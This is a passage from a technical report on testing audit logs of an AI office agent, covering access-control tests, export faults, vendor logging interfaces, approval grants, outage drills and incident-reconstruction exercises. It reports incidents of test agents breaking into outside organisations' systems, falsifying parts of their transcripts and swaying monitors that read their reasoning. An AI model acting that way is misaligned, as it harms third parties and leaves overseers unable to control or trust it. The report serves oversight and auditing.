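| Read metadata | Allow | Allow | Allow, own firm | Allow, audit period | Allow, named case | Refuse | Entries viewed |
| Read content | Refuse | Allow, open incident | Allow, own firm | Allow, sampled entries | Allow, named case | Refuse | Entries opened |
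| Search | Allow, metadata only | Allow, metadata only | Allow, own firm | Allow, audit period | Allow, named case | Refuse | Search terms |
| Export | Refuse | Allow, open incident | Allow, own firm | Allow, audit period | Allow, named case | Refuse | Filter, number of entries |
| Grant access | Refuse | Refuse | Allow, own firm | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | New reader, role |
| Change retention | Refuse | Refuse | Allow, lengthen only | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Old and new period |
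| Change logging settings | Allow, with a second approver | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Old and new setting |
| Delete | Refuse | Refuse | Allow, erasure of personal data | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Entry number, reason |

For each of the 48 cells, the tester signs in with an account that has only that role and attempts the operation. The tester then checks whether the system responded as the table requires, and whether it recorded an access entry with the account, the operation, the outcome and the details in the last column. Of the 22 cells that allow access, 20 set a limit, and for each of these the tester makes a second attempt just outside the limit. For example, an administrator exports their own firm's entries and then requests another firm's entry by its run number. That makes 68 attempts, of which the system should refuse 46.

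Refusals need as much testing as permissions. An auditor who cannot open an entry will report it the same day, but an engineer who has been wrongly given access to clients' contracts may never mention it. A log store that let every account do everything would pass all 22 tests of permitted access. Records of refusals are also useful because a failed attempt to delete log entries may be the first sign of a cover-up.

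A request can also fail for the wrong reason, such as an expired key, so the tester should send the same request from a role that is allowed to make it and confirm that it succeeds. The error message can also help show why a request failed. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* describes the interface through which a customer's security team retrieves records. A key that can read only the feed of events gets an error if it requests chats, and the error lists the permissions the key has and the ones it needs. The feed also records calls to this interface, so a tester can send the forbidden request and then look for its entry.

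The office agent can run commands, so its account needs a different kind of test. If the log is a file on the same machine, the agent might reach it directly even though the search page rejects its password. The tester scripts tool calls that try to read, overwrite and delete the log, and that search the machine for the credentials the harness uses to write it.

Real products often divide the administrator's role further. In Anthropic's enterprise product, only the Primary Owner can switch the interface on or off, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*. Owners can create keys for their own organisation, and Admins cannot see the page. The tester should repeat the administrator's column for each of these roles.

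Three of the operations can hide evidence, and vendors handle them differently:

- **Changing logging settings.** When an administrator turns off Anthropic's interface in its developer console, the feed records who did so and when, but Anthropic cannot recover ordinary events from the time it was off. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* explains that customers cannot disable its audit log in their settings once they have enabled it, and have to ask OpenAI's support staff. For the office agent, the tester switches logging off, performs ten known actions, switches it on again and checks that entries mark both ends of the gap.
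- **Changing retention.** A shorter retention period can work as a deletion. When a customer shortens the period for conversations, Anthropic's interface immediately stops returning older transcripts of sessions on users' machines, and lengthening the period later does not restore transcripts that have expired.
- **Deleting.** Some of Anthropic's keys can permanently delete chats and files through the same interface that reads them, while Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes a read-only version for government agencies. An auditor's key should never carry the permission to delete.

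An access entry is also less useful if it does not identify a person. Anthropic's feed identifies callers of the interface by their key, so if three analysts share a key, nobody can tell from the feed which of them read an entry. The same limit applies to Anthropic's own staff. *Access Transparency*, an option for eligible customers, adds an entry to the feed each time an Anthropic employee views a customer's retained data. Anthropic's sample entry gives a department and a reason, but the field for the employee's email address is empty. A customer could learn that somebody in the Safeguards department opened a message, but would need Anthropic's internal records to find out who.

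### Testing the export

Auditors usually work from an export, so they won't see any entry that the export drops. Testers can use the 6,000 seeded events to find most export faults.

Time filters can omit entries at the boundary between two exports. OpenAI's *Audit Logs* reference lists separate filters for events after a given second and events at or after it. Suppose an auditor requests entries after 09:00:00 and before 10:00:00, then entries after 10:00:00 and before 11:00:00. An event at exactly 10:00:00 appears in neither export. The tester should create events at these boundary times and confirm that the recommended filters return each one exactly once.

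Long query results arrive in pages. According to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*, a page contains 100 entries by default and at most 5,000, and a field shows whether more remain. If the office agent's log worked the same way, its 6,000 entries would fill 60 default pages, and a script that ignored this field would export only 100 entries without any error. The tester should also place several events with the same timestamp across a page break, add new events during the export, and interrupt a request halfway.

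Delays in indexing can leave permanent gaps in exported logs. Anthropic makes events available within a minute, but its *Design your compliance integration* warns that when customers export in fixed time windows, an entry indexed after its window has closed will not appear in a later one. It recommends overlapping the windows or repeating older queries, then removing duplicates by entry number. For the office agent, the tester measures the longest delay between a seeded event and its appearance in the log, and checks that the windows overlap by more than that.

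A log entry can also omit some content. By default, Anthropic's session transcripts cut each tool call's arguments, and each piece of text a tool returns, to 10,000 bytes, so an auditor would see only a sixth of a 60,000-byte contract. A client can request up to about a mebibyte. Anthropic's *Access audit logs* describes a separate downloadable log that identifies chats and projects only by number, without titles or content. The tester compares the exported fields with those in the specification and checks that the export marks every shortened value.

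The last step is to compare the export with the log store. Anthropic's interface returns no total count or checksum. A customer who must attest that an export is complete is advised to save its start and end positions, the number of records, the time and the identifier of the last request. These details can show that the customer read every record available through the interface, but not whether any records in the store were missing from it. Before release, the office agent's engineers can list the entry numbers and hashes directly from the store and compare them with the export.

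Exports should have their own access entries. Anthropic records the start of an audit-log export and the download of the file as separate events. The download link stays active for 24 hours, so a tester should try the link from a second account and check that every download creates an entry.

### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces expose

In late 2026, both companies give office customers much more detail than they give developers who build products on their programming interfaces, or APIs.

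| Record | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API audit log | Changes to users, projects, keys and settings; login failures | No fixed period, and no guarantee of permanent availability |
| OpenAI's stored API responses | Response data from its main interface for developers | At least 30 days by default |
| Anthropic's Activity Feed | Who did what and when, without prompts or replies | Six years |
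| Anthropic's transcripts of sessions on users' machines | Prompts, replies, tool calls and results | Six years by default, or the customer's own period |
| Anthropic's transcripts of most cloud sessions | The same | No default period; users can delete them |

OpenAI provides log files for ChatGPT Enterprise, each covering a window of time, and calls them immutable. A customer can test this claim by downloading the same file twice, some weeks apart, and comparing the hashes. Elastic, whose software collects these files, lists eight categories, including conversation messages, sign-ins and the use of custom agents.

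If the developer had built the office agent on OpenAI's or Anthropic's API, the email to the lawyer would not appear in OpenAI's audit log or Anthropic's feed. Both cover administrative activity, and Anthropic's interface excludes prompts and replies from products that connect with an API key, so an auditor would need the developer's own log. Coverage can be even narrower when a customer goes through a cloud company. Anthropic's interface does not cover its programming agent, Claude Code, when a customer runs it through Microsoft Foundry, so that customer has to rely on Microsoft's records or its own.

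Some customers have the vendor retain none of their content, usually to protect confidential data. At OpenAI, this setting overrides any request to store a response on the main developer interfaces. It also keeps customer content out of the abuse-detection logs, which OpenAI otherwise holds for up to 30 days, but does not affect the audit log of administrative events. At Anthropic, sessions without retention do not appear among the transcripts. These customers therefore have no provider's copy of the model traffic to check their own records against, as Dai and colleagues did with their ledger.

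The opt-out does not cover every OpenAI function. One exception is a function for agents whose data remains until the customer deletes it. OpenAI also keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for review. A tester can send a unique phrase through each function and then try to retrieve it. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic requires at least 30 days' retention for its Fable and Mythos models, though eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models without it. The AI Act will require six months' retention for logs of high-risk systems, so a customer with such a system has to keep its own logs.

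### Grants tied to an action's arguments

A complete log entry for an email does not show that anyone allowed the agent to send it. A general grant might permit the office agent to send email. A grant tied to the action's arguments specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash, so it would not cover sending the same contract to a different address or an edited contract to the approved recipient.

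Zhao's case of the email to a press address shows the difference between a grant from the authorisation server and a click in the chat window. The agent's log entry gives the recipient, the attachment's hash and a confirmation made in the chat window under the user's account. The gateway's record shows the delivery and a matching hash, so the email was certainly sent. But the firm's policy requires a grant, and the server never issued one.

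The confirmation does not show that a person approved the email, because the agent's own interface wrote it and could have written the same entry if nobody had clicked. As with omitted actions, no sound rule could use the entry to establish approval. Zhao quotes a similar position from the IETF's September draft, that local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Under the draft, each firm decides which actions need a grant. If a firm's policy accepted a click, this email might not be a violation, but the claim that a person approved it would still depend on the agent's own record.

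The firm could reasonably object that its user may have wanted to send the document. Zhao accepts that the verdict does not rule this out, and even a grant would not show what the user understood. Asking people to approve every email separately may also encourage them to click without reading. Zhao's policy therefore allows one grant to list several documents for one recipient, which saves clicks and can still be checked.

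A tester can seed permission failures in the same way as missing entries:

| Seeded case | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| The script changes the recipient after approval | No grant for the new recipient |
| The script adds a blind copy after approval | No grant for the added recipient |
| The script changes one character of the attachment | A hash that differs from the one in the grant |
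| The user clicks to confirm while the authorisation server is disconnected | A confirmation without a grant |
| The agent obtains a grant on its own behalf | A grant without a person's approval |
| The email leaves after the grant has expired | A send time later than the expiry time |
| One grant lists three documents, and the agent sends each separately | Three emails that match one grant |

Zhao recommends that the gateway check the grant before it delivers an email. The tester should run each case once with that check on, to see whether it blocks the first six cases, and once with it off, to see whether an auditor could find the violation afterwards. If an email leaves without a grant and the log records this correctly, the access control has failed but the log has passed. If the log lists a grant that the server never issued, the log has failed too.

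### Privacy and the auditor's need for content

An auditor needs some access to content to check recipients or attachments. The developer also has reason to want this access, because it helps detect misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that examines each exchange separately and then discards it will miss the pattern. Stolen credentials are also hard to detect without a record of normal use.

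Customers have a strong case for having their own staff review the logs. Many work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. They told Anthropic that only their own staff, already trained and cleared for the work, should review such material. If a law firm uses the office agent, its clients' contracts could also leak from an outside auditor's copy of the log.

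In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' approaches to data retention. Their designs have since become more similar, and both now let customers keep the data on infrastructure the customers control while automated systems look for misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a design in which the company receives the category and severity of an alert and the customer receives the full alert. The category and severity may be enough to stop an attacker but would not be enough to test a log, because an auditor cannot compare them with the recipients in a mail server's record.

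Customer custody also means the organisation under audit may hold both the evidence and the encryption keys to it. An anchor held by the auditor would expose a rewritten log, but it would not force the customer to produce the entries. Anthropic's interface handles one form of this problem well. If a customer's encryption key is unavailable, it withholds the transcripts of sessions on users' machines but still lists the sessions, so an auditor can at least identify what is missing.

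Three methods give an auditor some content without handing over the whole log:

- **Redaction.** The developer replaces names and addresses before the auditor reads the entries. If each address always becomes the same code, and the mail server's record uses the same codes, the auditor can still match recipients. The auditor cannot tell whether a code stands for the client's lawyer or a journalist, and has to trust whoever made the replacements.
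- **Staged access.** The auditor starts with metadata, then requests the content of entries that disagree with an independent record, plus a random sample. Each request needs a reason and leaves an access entry. The random sample is essential, because an email with the wrong recipient can have perfectly normal metadata.
- **On-site reading.** The auditor reads full entries on the customer's premises and takes away only notes. This protects privileged material best, but nobody else can repeat the work, and the customer controls the software that displays the entries. The auditor should bring the anchored fingerprints and a separate verifier.

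Staged access is the most sensible default for the office agent, with on-site reading for privileged documents. Redaction alone would hide the field that most disputes about an email depend on. The conflict between access and confidentiality is much smaller before release, because the 6,000 seeded events can use invented clients and contracts, which an outside assessor can read in full. The tester can use the same data to try out the arrangements for after release, by redacting a copy of the log and checking how many of the planted errors an auditor still finds.

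## Test exercises: outages, heavy load and reconstructing an incident

Reconciliation, tampering tests and access tests are easiest to run while the log store is up and the office agent is doing ordinary work. But log entries are more likely to go missing during an outage or a surge in traffic, and the people who later need them will be trying to work out what went wrong. Two exercises cover these conditions. Both take place in a test environment, which is a separate copy of the system with invented data. In a failure test, the tester breaks parts of the system and counts the entries that survive. In a reconstruction exercise, organisers stage an incident, and a team that did not see it has to explain it from the logs.

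### Breaking the logging system on purpose

The tester keeps sending seeded events during each failure and compares the log with the independent records afterwards. Those records must not depend on the part that fails. If the mail server keeps its record on the same disk as the log, filling the disk prevents both from being written.

| Failure | How the tester causes it | What the log should show afterwards |
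|---|---|---|
| Storage unreachable | Block the route between the harness and the log store for ten minutes | Every entry, with its original time |
| Storage full | Fill the disk until writes fail | The behaviour that the developer documented, and the time it began |
| Clock shifted | Move one component's clock forward an hour, then back | Call numbers in the right order, and an entry for each change of clock |
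| Component restarted | Stop the harness, the queue and the log store in turn, each during a tool call | One entry for each action, and a hash chain that still verifies |
| Peak load | Send entries at the highest expected rate for an hour | A miss rate within the threshold, and no long delay before entries appear |

A wrong clock can cause evidence to be deleted, as well as confuse the order of events. If the log store's clock jumps forward by seven months, a rule that deletes entries after six months will treat today's entries as expired. The tester should simulate that jump on a copy of the log and check that somebody has to confirm the deletion.

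Restarts matter most when they interrupt an action. Suppose the harness writes a log entry only after a tool call ends. If it crashes after the mail server accepts an email but before it writes the entry, the log has no record of the email. A safer harness logs the intended action before the call and the result afterwards. The tester can stop such a harness at several points. Stopping it before it writes anything should leave neither an entry nor an email. If the tester stops it after the first entry, either just before it sends the email or just after, the log shows an intended action with no result. An auditor then needs the mail server's record to find out whether the email was sent.

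The load test should use traffic like that of agents, which produce much more than people typing into a chat window. According to a technical report from OpenAI, agents in one of its internal tests kept a software package server so busy that it became unavailable on 4 July 2026. The responders preserved the server's storage before bringing a replacement online. Testers can rehearse that step by rebuilding a component from scratch and checking that its old records are still readable.

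### Sizing a buffer for a ten-minute outage

A buffer is temporary storage that holds entries while the log store is unreachable. Its size depends on the rate of entries, their average size and the length of the outage. For a service that runs many office agents and writes 5,000 entries a second at 2 kilobytes each, ten minutes require:

5,000 × 2 kilobytes × 600 seconds = 6 gigabytes

After an outage fills the 6-gigabyte buffer with three million entries, the log store must clear this backlog while new entries keep arriving at 10 megabytes a second. If the store can write 12 megabytes a second, only 2 are left for the backlog, and clearing it takes 50 minutes. A store that can write 20 megabytes a second clears it in ten minutes. If a second outage begins 20 minutes into the slower recovery, the buffer still holds 3.6 gigabytes and fills again in four minutes, so the tester should cause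 two outages in quick succession.

Calculations based on averages can also overestimate how long the buffer will last. If one entry in a hundred contains a 60-kilobyte script that the agent ran as a command, the average entry size rises to about 2.6 kilobytes and the buffer fills in less than eight minutes. Traffic may also be uneven across machines. If the buffer is split across 100 machines, with 60 megabytes on each, a machine that receives three times the average traffic fills its part in 200 seconds.

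A buffer in memory is lost when the machine restarts, so the tester should disconnect the log store for five minutes, restart the harness and only then reconnect the store. The tester should also check whether the harness anchors the entries waiting in the buffer. If it doesn't, a ten-minute outage raises the number of entries open to rewriting from 300,000 to three million, even with an anchor every minute.

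### Stopping the agent or letting it continue

Suppose the outage lasts twelve minutes but the buffer fills after ten. The developer has to decide in advance whether the agents stop or continue without a record.

If they carry on, the log loses 600,000 entries. Even if the service ran at its peak rate all day, that would be 0.14 per cent of the day's entries, which is more than the office agent's specification allows. An employee or intruder who wants to keep an action off the record would also have a reason to cause an outage.

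If the agents stop, every customer loses two minutes of service, and an attacker can halt the whole product by attacking its log. An agent stopped halfway through replacing a set of files may also leave the folder unusable, and stopping one that controls a building's cooling might be more dangerous than letting it run unrecorded.

For the office agent, the best rule is probably to stop emails, commands and web requests when the buffer is full, because they can make changes or disclose information in ways that nobody can undo. File reads could continue for a while, since the agent cannot pass on what it reads while those actions are stopped. To test the rule, the tester checks that the mail server's record contains no email sent after the stop.

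Whichever rule the developer chooses, the harness should count the unrecorded actions in each class and, when storage is working again, write the totals to the log with the start and end times of the gap. These counts take up only a few bytes. The log will still be incomplete, but an auditor asked about an email from those two minutes can answer "undecidable" and explain why.

### How long OpenAI took to trace an incident

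A log that survives all these failures is still of little use if nobody can work out from it what happened. Two investigations in 2026 show what a reconstruction exercise should measure.

In July, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Mondaq, a legal commentary site, counted roughly ten days between the agents' reported escape, around 9 July, and OpenAI's discovery that its own test was responsible. The dates in OpenAI's report support several figures, depending on which event the count starts from.

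| Start of the count | Date | Days until OpenAI made the link on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet | 8 July | 12 |
| Agents first obtain data from Hugging Face's internal systems | 11 July | 9 |
| Hugging Face announces the break-in | 16 July | 4 |
| OpenAI's monitoring raises the alert that led to its response | 19 July | 1 |

Staff needed about a day once they started looking. Most of the delay came before anyone suspected a connection, so an exercise should separately time how long staff take to notice an incident, attribute it and produce a full account.

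People had read the records of earlier alerts, but nobody had connected them. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the package server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, another alert led responders to an administrator-level break-in on the same server. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not see the significance of the message board at that time. Organisers can test for this failure by planting two minor alerts in the weeks before a staged incident and scoring whether the team links them to it.

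OpenAI made the connection by comparing its evidence with another organisation's. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. Three days later its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same account, based on a talk by OpenAI. For the office agent, organisers can give the team a copy of an email as the recipient received it and see whether any identifier in it also appears in the log.

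Testers should also check whether they can trace each action to a specific agent, because many of OpenAI's agents shared one account on the package server, and the account's name alone does not show which agent acted.

### Searching millions of transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a model had gained access to real organisations' systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the access.

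Anthropic corrected this result in a later assessment. To save time, the company had relied on AI agents for the search, and the agents had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Staff came across the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The set contained a fourth incident, from January.

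People found the omission while compiling the records for another purpose. In an exercise, organisers can check for such omissions deliberately by listing all runs from a separate source, such as the job scheduler or the billing system, and confirming that the search covered each one. The fourth incident was discovered seven months after it happened, so a log kept only for the AI Act's six-month minimum would have been gone by August.

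Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding the known incidents is a sensible check, but four cases are too few to show that a search is reliable. If the search catches each incident with probability r, it catches all four with probability r⁴, which is about 5 per cent when r is 0.47. The result is therefore compatible with a search that misses about half of all incidents. The search's designers also already knew what these four looked like. Planting 59 invented incidents among the transcripts and finding all of them would raise the lower bound on r to 0.95.

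Outsiders may also find activity that a company has not reported. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, independent investigators told Reuters about ten more websites where OpenAI's agents had left messages, and OpenAI said its review was still under way. Testers can count the findings an investigation missed in a staged incident because they have a complete list of what there was to find, which nobody has for a real incident.

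### How well people and models read logs

Investigators of large incidents can't read everything themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work by three researchers at OpenAI's offices, on terms agreed with the company. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable".

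Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told reporters that the reasoning of the agents under investigation often swayed the AI's analysis. "The dominant thing was it was very credulous," he said in an article carried by The Indian Express. The agents' private vocabulary led both the AI and the researchers to make further errors. The researchers thought "PHASEONE" was a project stage until their third visit, when they learned that it was an agent's name.

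Anthropic found a similar weakness when it tested whether its new monitors would have caught its own incidents. A monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

The reading test in *Hearsay* measured such credulity under controlled conditions. Dai and colleagues required the models to name the programming fault, look for alterations, quote their evidence and mark which passages were corroborated, meaning that they rested on more than the agent's own words. A mechanical rule was then used to check who had written each passage.

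| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered records | Flagged clean records | Overstated its corroborated evidence by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% | 18 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% | 55 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% | 46 points |
| Human majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% | Not measured |

Sonnet 5 has the best balance of detections and false alarms, but it would still be poor at screening a log. If 10 records in 1,000 had been altered, it would flag about 5 of them along with about 50 clean ones, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. For Gemini, about one in fifty would be. Sonnet 5 was no better at detecting large alterations than small ones.

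Readers did even worse with missing entries. When asked directly whether the 14 aider records with an omitted reply were faithful, Sonnet 5 objected to 7 and DeepSeek to 8. But Sonnet 5 also objected to 5 of 13 honest records, and DeepSeek to 11 of 14, so neither could tell an omission from an honest record. Invented sentences were easier to detect. Sonnet 5 flagged all 14 when asked directly, although it had accepted them when asked only what had happened. A reconstruction team should therefore have to answer an explicit question about whether the log is faithful.

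Giving the models a second record, the ledger from outside the harness, changed their success rate in naming the fault by two points or less in the main set of runs, and they often cited ledger rows that contained the agent's own words. The researchers did not ask the models to find alterations with the ledger, so the experiment does not show whether it would have helped with that task. Mechanical two-way reconciliation of the same kinds of record had found most alterations, so it is the safer first step for a team with two records.

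The 2026 incident suggests that exercises should also include false log entries. METR reports that agents falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as though they had run a different command. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing and did not set out to check it, so the disagreement remains unresolved. An operating system's record of the processes that ran could settle it for any given command.

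### A schedule and scoring sheet

For the office agent, the organisers write a script in which the agent emails a contract to the wrong person, a sub-agent uploads a second contract to a website, and a scheduled job repeats the upload that night. The harness blocks another email. The organisers hide these actions among thousands of ordinary ones, let two agents share an account, and make the log lose four minutes of entries. They also change one entry in the copy the team will receive.

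| When | Organisers | Reconstruction team |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before | Fix the scoring rules and deposit the planned findings with an outside party | Learns the log's format |
| Days before the incident | Trigger two minor alerts | Handles them as routine work |
| Day 1 | Check that the environment is isolated, then stage the incident | Absent |
| Day 2 | Correct the list of findings from the independent records | Absent |
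| Day 8, 09:00 | Pass on a complaint that a stranger has a client's contract | Starts work with the log alone |
| Day 8, 17:00 | Collect the first account | Submits it with the entry numbers it relies on |
| Day 9 | Hand over the independent records | Submits a second account by 17:00 |
| Day 10 | Score both accounts | Explains which entries it could not find or understand |

The organisers correct their list on day 2 because a live model may have done something that was not in the script. The week's wait allows time for overnight jobs, log rotation and retention rules to damage the record, as they might in practice.

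A finding is a statement that the organisers can check, such as "the agent emailed contract B to this address at 14:06". It counts as correct if the action and its target match the list, the time is within a minute, and the cited entries exist. Checking the citations is worthwhile because, in *Hearsay*, between 4 and 15 per cent of the passages that the models quoted were not in the material. A team can also score by saying that the records are insufficient to establish something and naming the missing record.

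The sheet below shows an invented result for the first account.

| Part of the account | Findings on the list | Correct | Missed | Wrong | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent, run and account acted | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 h 10 min |
| What the agent did | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 5 h 30 min |
| Which systems and people it affected | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 h 15 min |
| When each action happened | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 h 40 min |
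| What the records cannot settle | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 h 30 min |
| Total | 28 | 22 | 6 | 2 | |

The team identified 79 per cent of the findings, and 22 of its 24 statements were correct. Both figures are necessary because a team could raise the first by guessing. On day 10 the organisers look up each missed finding in the log. If there is no entry for it, the developer needs to repair the logging. Otherwise, the fault lies in the search tools, the format or the team's training.

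The sheet has no row for the agent's motives. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. After a fuller analysis, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model had written. Organisers who want an account of motives should score it separately and require evidence other than the agent's own explanation.

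Time limits for an exercise can come from the developer's own incident response plans. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. By that standard, a team that needed more than two hours to identify the agent would have been too slow to rely on to contain the incident, even if its final account was good.

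### Differences between the test environment and production

A test environment usually has fewer machines than the real service, newer data and staff who know an exercise is under way. A search that takes two seconds on 6,000 events may time out on the 432 million that a busy service could write in a day. The organisers can fill the log with synthetic entries up to the expected volume and leave the on-call staff out of the planning.

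The harness and its standing instructions matter as much as the volume, because they affect what the agent does. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the production harness and instructions of Codex, its programming agent. An exercise with a simplified research harness could therefore produce actions that customers' agents rarely take, and miss logging faults in the product. The office agent's exercise should use the release version of everything except the data.

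The environment may also differ from its description. Anthropic's models were told they had no internet access, but the connection was open, and neither Anthropic nor its partner knew. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* now calls for cyber evaluations to run without internet access by default, and for somebody to verify the configuration before each one begins. The same check matters in a log exercise, because an open connection could let a staged email reach a real lawyer. Organisers can have the harness request a harmless outside page and confirm, at a gateway outside the environment, that no traffic left.

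Outsiders could take part in these exercises through two existing arrangements, EU regulatory sandboxes and joint exercises between national AI safety institutes. A sandbox lets a developer test an AI system in a controlled setting, under an authority's supervision, before selling it. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, the authority writes an exit report on the activities and results, which the developer can use as evidence of compliance. A reconstruction exercise would suit a sandbox well if the authority's staff reconstructed the incident, since they may one day have to read the log without the developer's help. In a joint exercise, one institute could stage the incident and another could reconstruct it with its own tools, which would reveal any part of the log that only the developer's software can read.

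## Which tests carry over from regulated systems with a narrow purpose

Routers, hospital record systems, medicine factories, lane-keeping cars and trading algorithms keep logs under published rules, several of which require tests before the product is sold or used. Copying these procedures would save an AI developer work, and regulators who already trust them might accept the results more readily. But each of these products does one job, and the procedures depend on that more than is usually clear from the texts.

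### Security products under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. ND iTC (2025), a group drawn from industry, government, test laboratories and universities, wrote the evaluators' instructions for routers, firewalls and other network devices. A table lists the events that a device must log. The device must also log administrators' actions, such as changing a security setting or deleting a cryptographic key.

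The evaluator triggers every event on the list, in each of its forms. If a device has three ways to log in, the evaluator tests all three, and also tests opening and closing a connection with each encryption protocol. When an event involves two components of a distributed product, both must log it. If one component starts an event and another records it, the log entry must identify the one that started it.

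The manufacturer's manual must show an example log entry for every event. The evaluator checks that the real entries match the manual's format and that their fields hold proper values. Entries must also be specific, so when a device rejects a security certificate, the entry must identify the certificate and give a reason, such as an expired date or an invalid signature.

To test storage, the evaluator fills the log's local storage, restarts the device, and in some cases triggers an event while the link to an outside log server is interrupted. After the restart, log entries must still be there if the manufacturer describes the local log as persistent, and must be gone if it describes the log as non-persistent. A pass therefore shows that the device matches its description, but the behavior described may still be too weak for an auditor's purposes.

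Under ND iTC's rules, the whole evaluation fails if there is a single activity the evaluator cannot successfully complete. In rare cases, the certification body, which oversees the evaluation, can agree to modify or omit an activity, and the report must document this. The certification body also decides whether the evaluator may use tests written by the developer. Unlike the office agent's specification, the instructions do not allow any percentage of log entries to be missing. The evaluator causes an event and checks whether the log has an entry for it, which makes sense for software that handles the same event the same way every time.

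### Health-record software in the United States

The US health department's technology office, ONC, runs a certification programme for health-record software. One criterion, on auditable events, covers actions on patient data, including additions, changes, deletions, queries, printing and copying, as well as switching the log on or off. The software must not be able to change or delete log entries, and must be able to detect alterations. A second criterion, on audit reports, requires the software to let users select a period and sort the entries by each field.

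A tester can check both by performing the listed actions, finding the entries and sorting a report. To pass, the software has to demonstrate every required capability. A certification body authorised by ONC decides whether to certify the software, using results from an accredited laboratory or, for some criteria, the developer's own declaration.

Recent rule changes have loosened these requirements. The criteria used to specify one version of the Network Time Protocol, an internet method for synchronising clocks, but now accept any version that keeps accurate time (ONC, *Overview and Key Dates*, 2024). A later proposal would remove both audit criteria, along with the one on authentication and access control, on the day a final rule takes effect (ONC, *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*). *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*, by the health software certifier Drummond Group, calls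 the removal a notable shift because the criteria have served as a baseline check of audit logging.

US privacy law would still require hospitals to record activity in their systems, but a certificate would no longer show that anyone had checked whether the software can record this activity. The procedure is worth copying for an AI developer either way.

### Medicines manufacturing

US rules on electronic records in medicines manufacturing, known as Part 11, require companies to validate their systems. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, validation must ensure that systems are accurate and reliable and can recognise invalid or altered records. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) describes the audit trail as a computer-generated, time-stamped record of operators' entries and of actions that create, modify or delete records. Changes to a record must not hide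 the earlier information.

The Part 11 list does not include reading a record, although the health-record criterion includes queries. Half of the office agent's 6,000 seeded events are file reads, so a log built only to the Part 11 wording could omit those 3,000 events.

Enforcement is also milder than the wording suggests. In *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, the FDA, the US medicines regulator, says it does not intend to enforce the validation and audit-trail requirements while it re-examines the rules, within limits set by the guidance. Companies must still keep the records that other medicines law requires, and the agency can act if they don't.

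Under the European equivalent, the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011) to the guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), companies should consider an audit trail based on a risk assessment, and review it regularly. The 2025 draft revision, also titled *Annex 11* and published with PIC/S, an international scheme for medicines inspectors, is much more specific. Systems in which users can change data, settings or access rights must log "all manual user interactions", with the user, the old and new values, the time and the reason for the change. Nobody may edit the entries. If someone can change the system clock or switch off the audit trail, doing so must create an entry, and only an administrator who isn't involved in production may have that power.

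The medicine's manufacturer tests the system against its own written requirements, giving priority to areas such as audit trails, access rights and restoring backups. A test counts only if it traces back to a requirement. The manufacturer must finish testing before it uses the system, and inspectors see the evidence later. The manufacturer may grant itself conditional approval if a documented assessment shows that the remaining faults will not affect product quality, patient safety or data integrity. Under the PIC/S draft, it remains fully accountable even when a supplier did the testing.

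A strict reading of the draft would leave an agent's tool calls out of the log, because they are not manual interactions. A company could include them by treating the agent as a user with a personal account and no administrator rights. The reason field would then contain the model's explanation, which an auditor should trust less than a record of what the model did.

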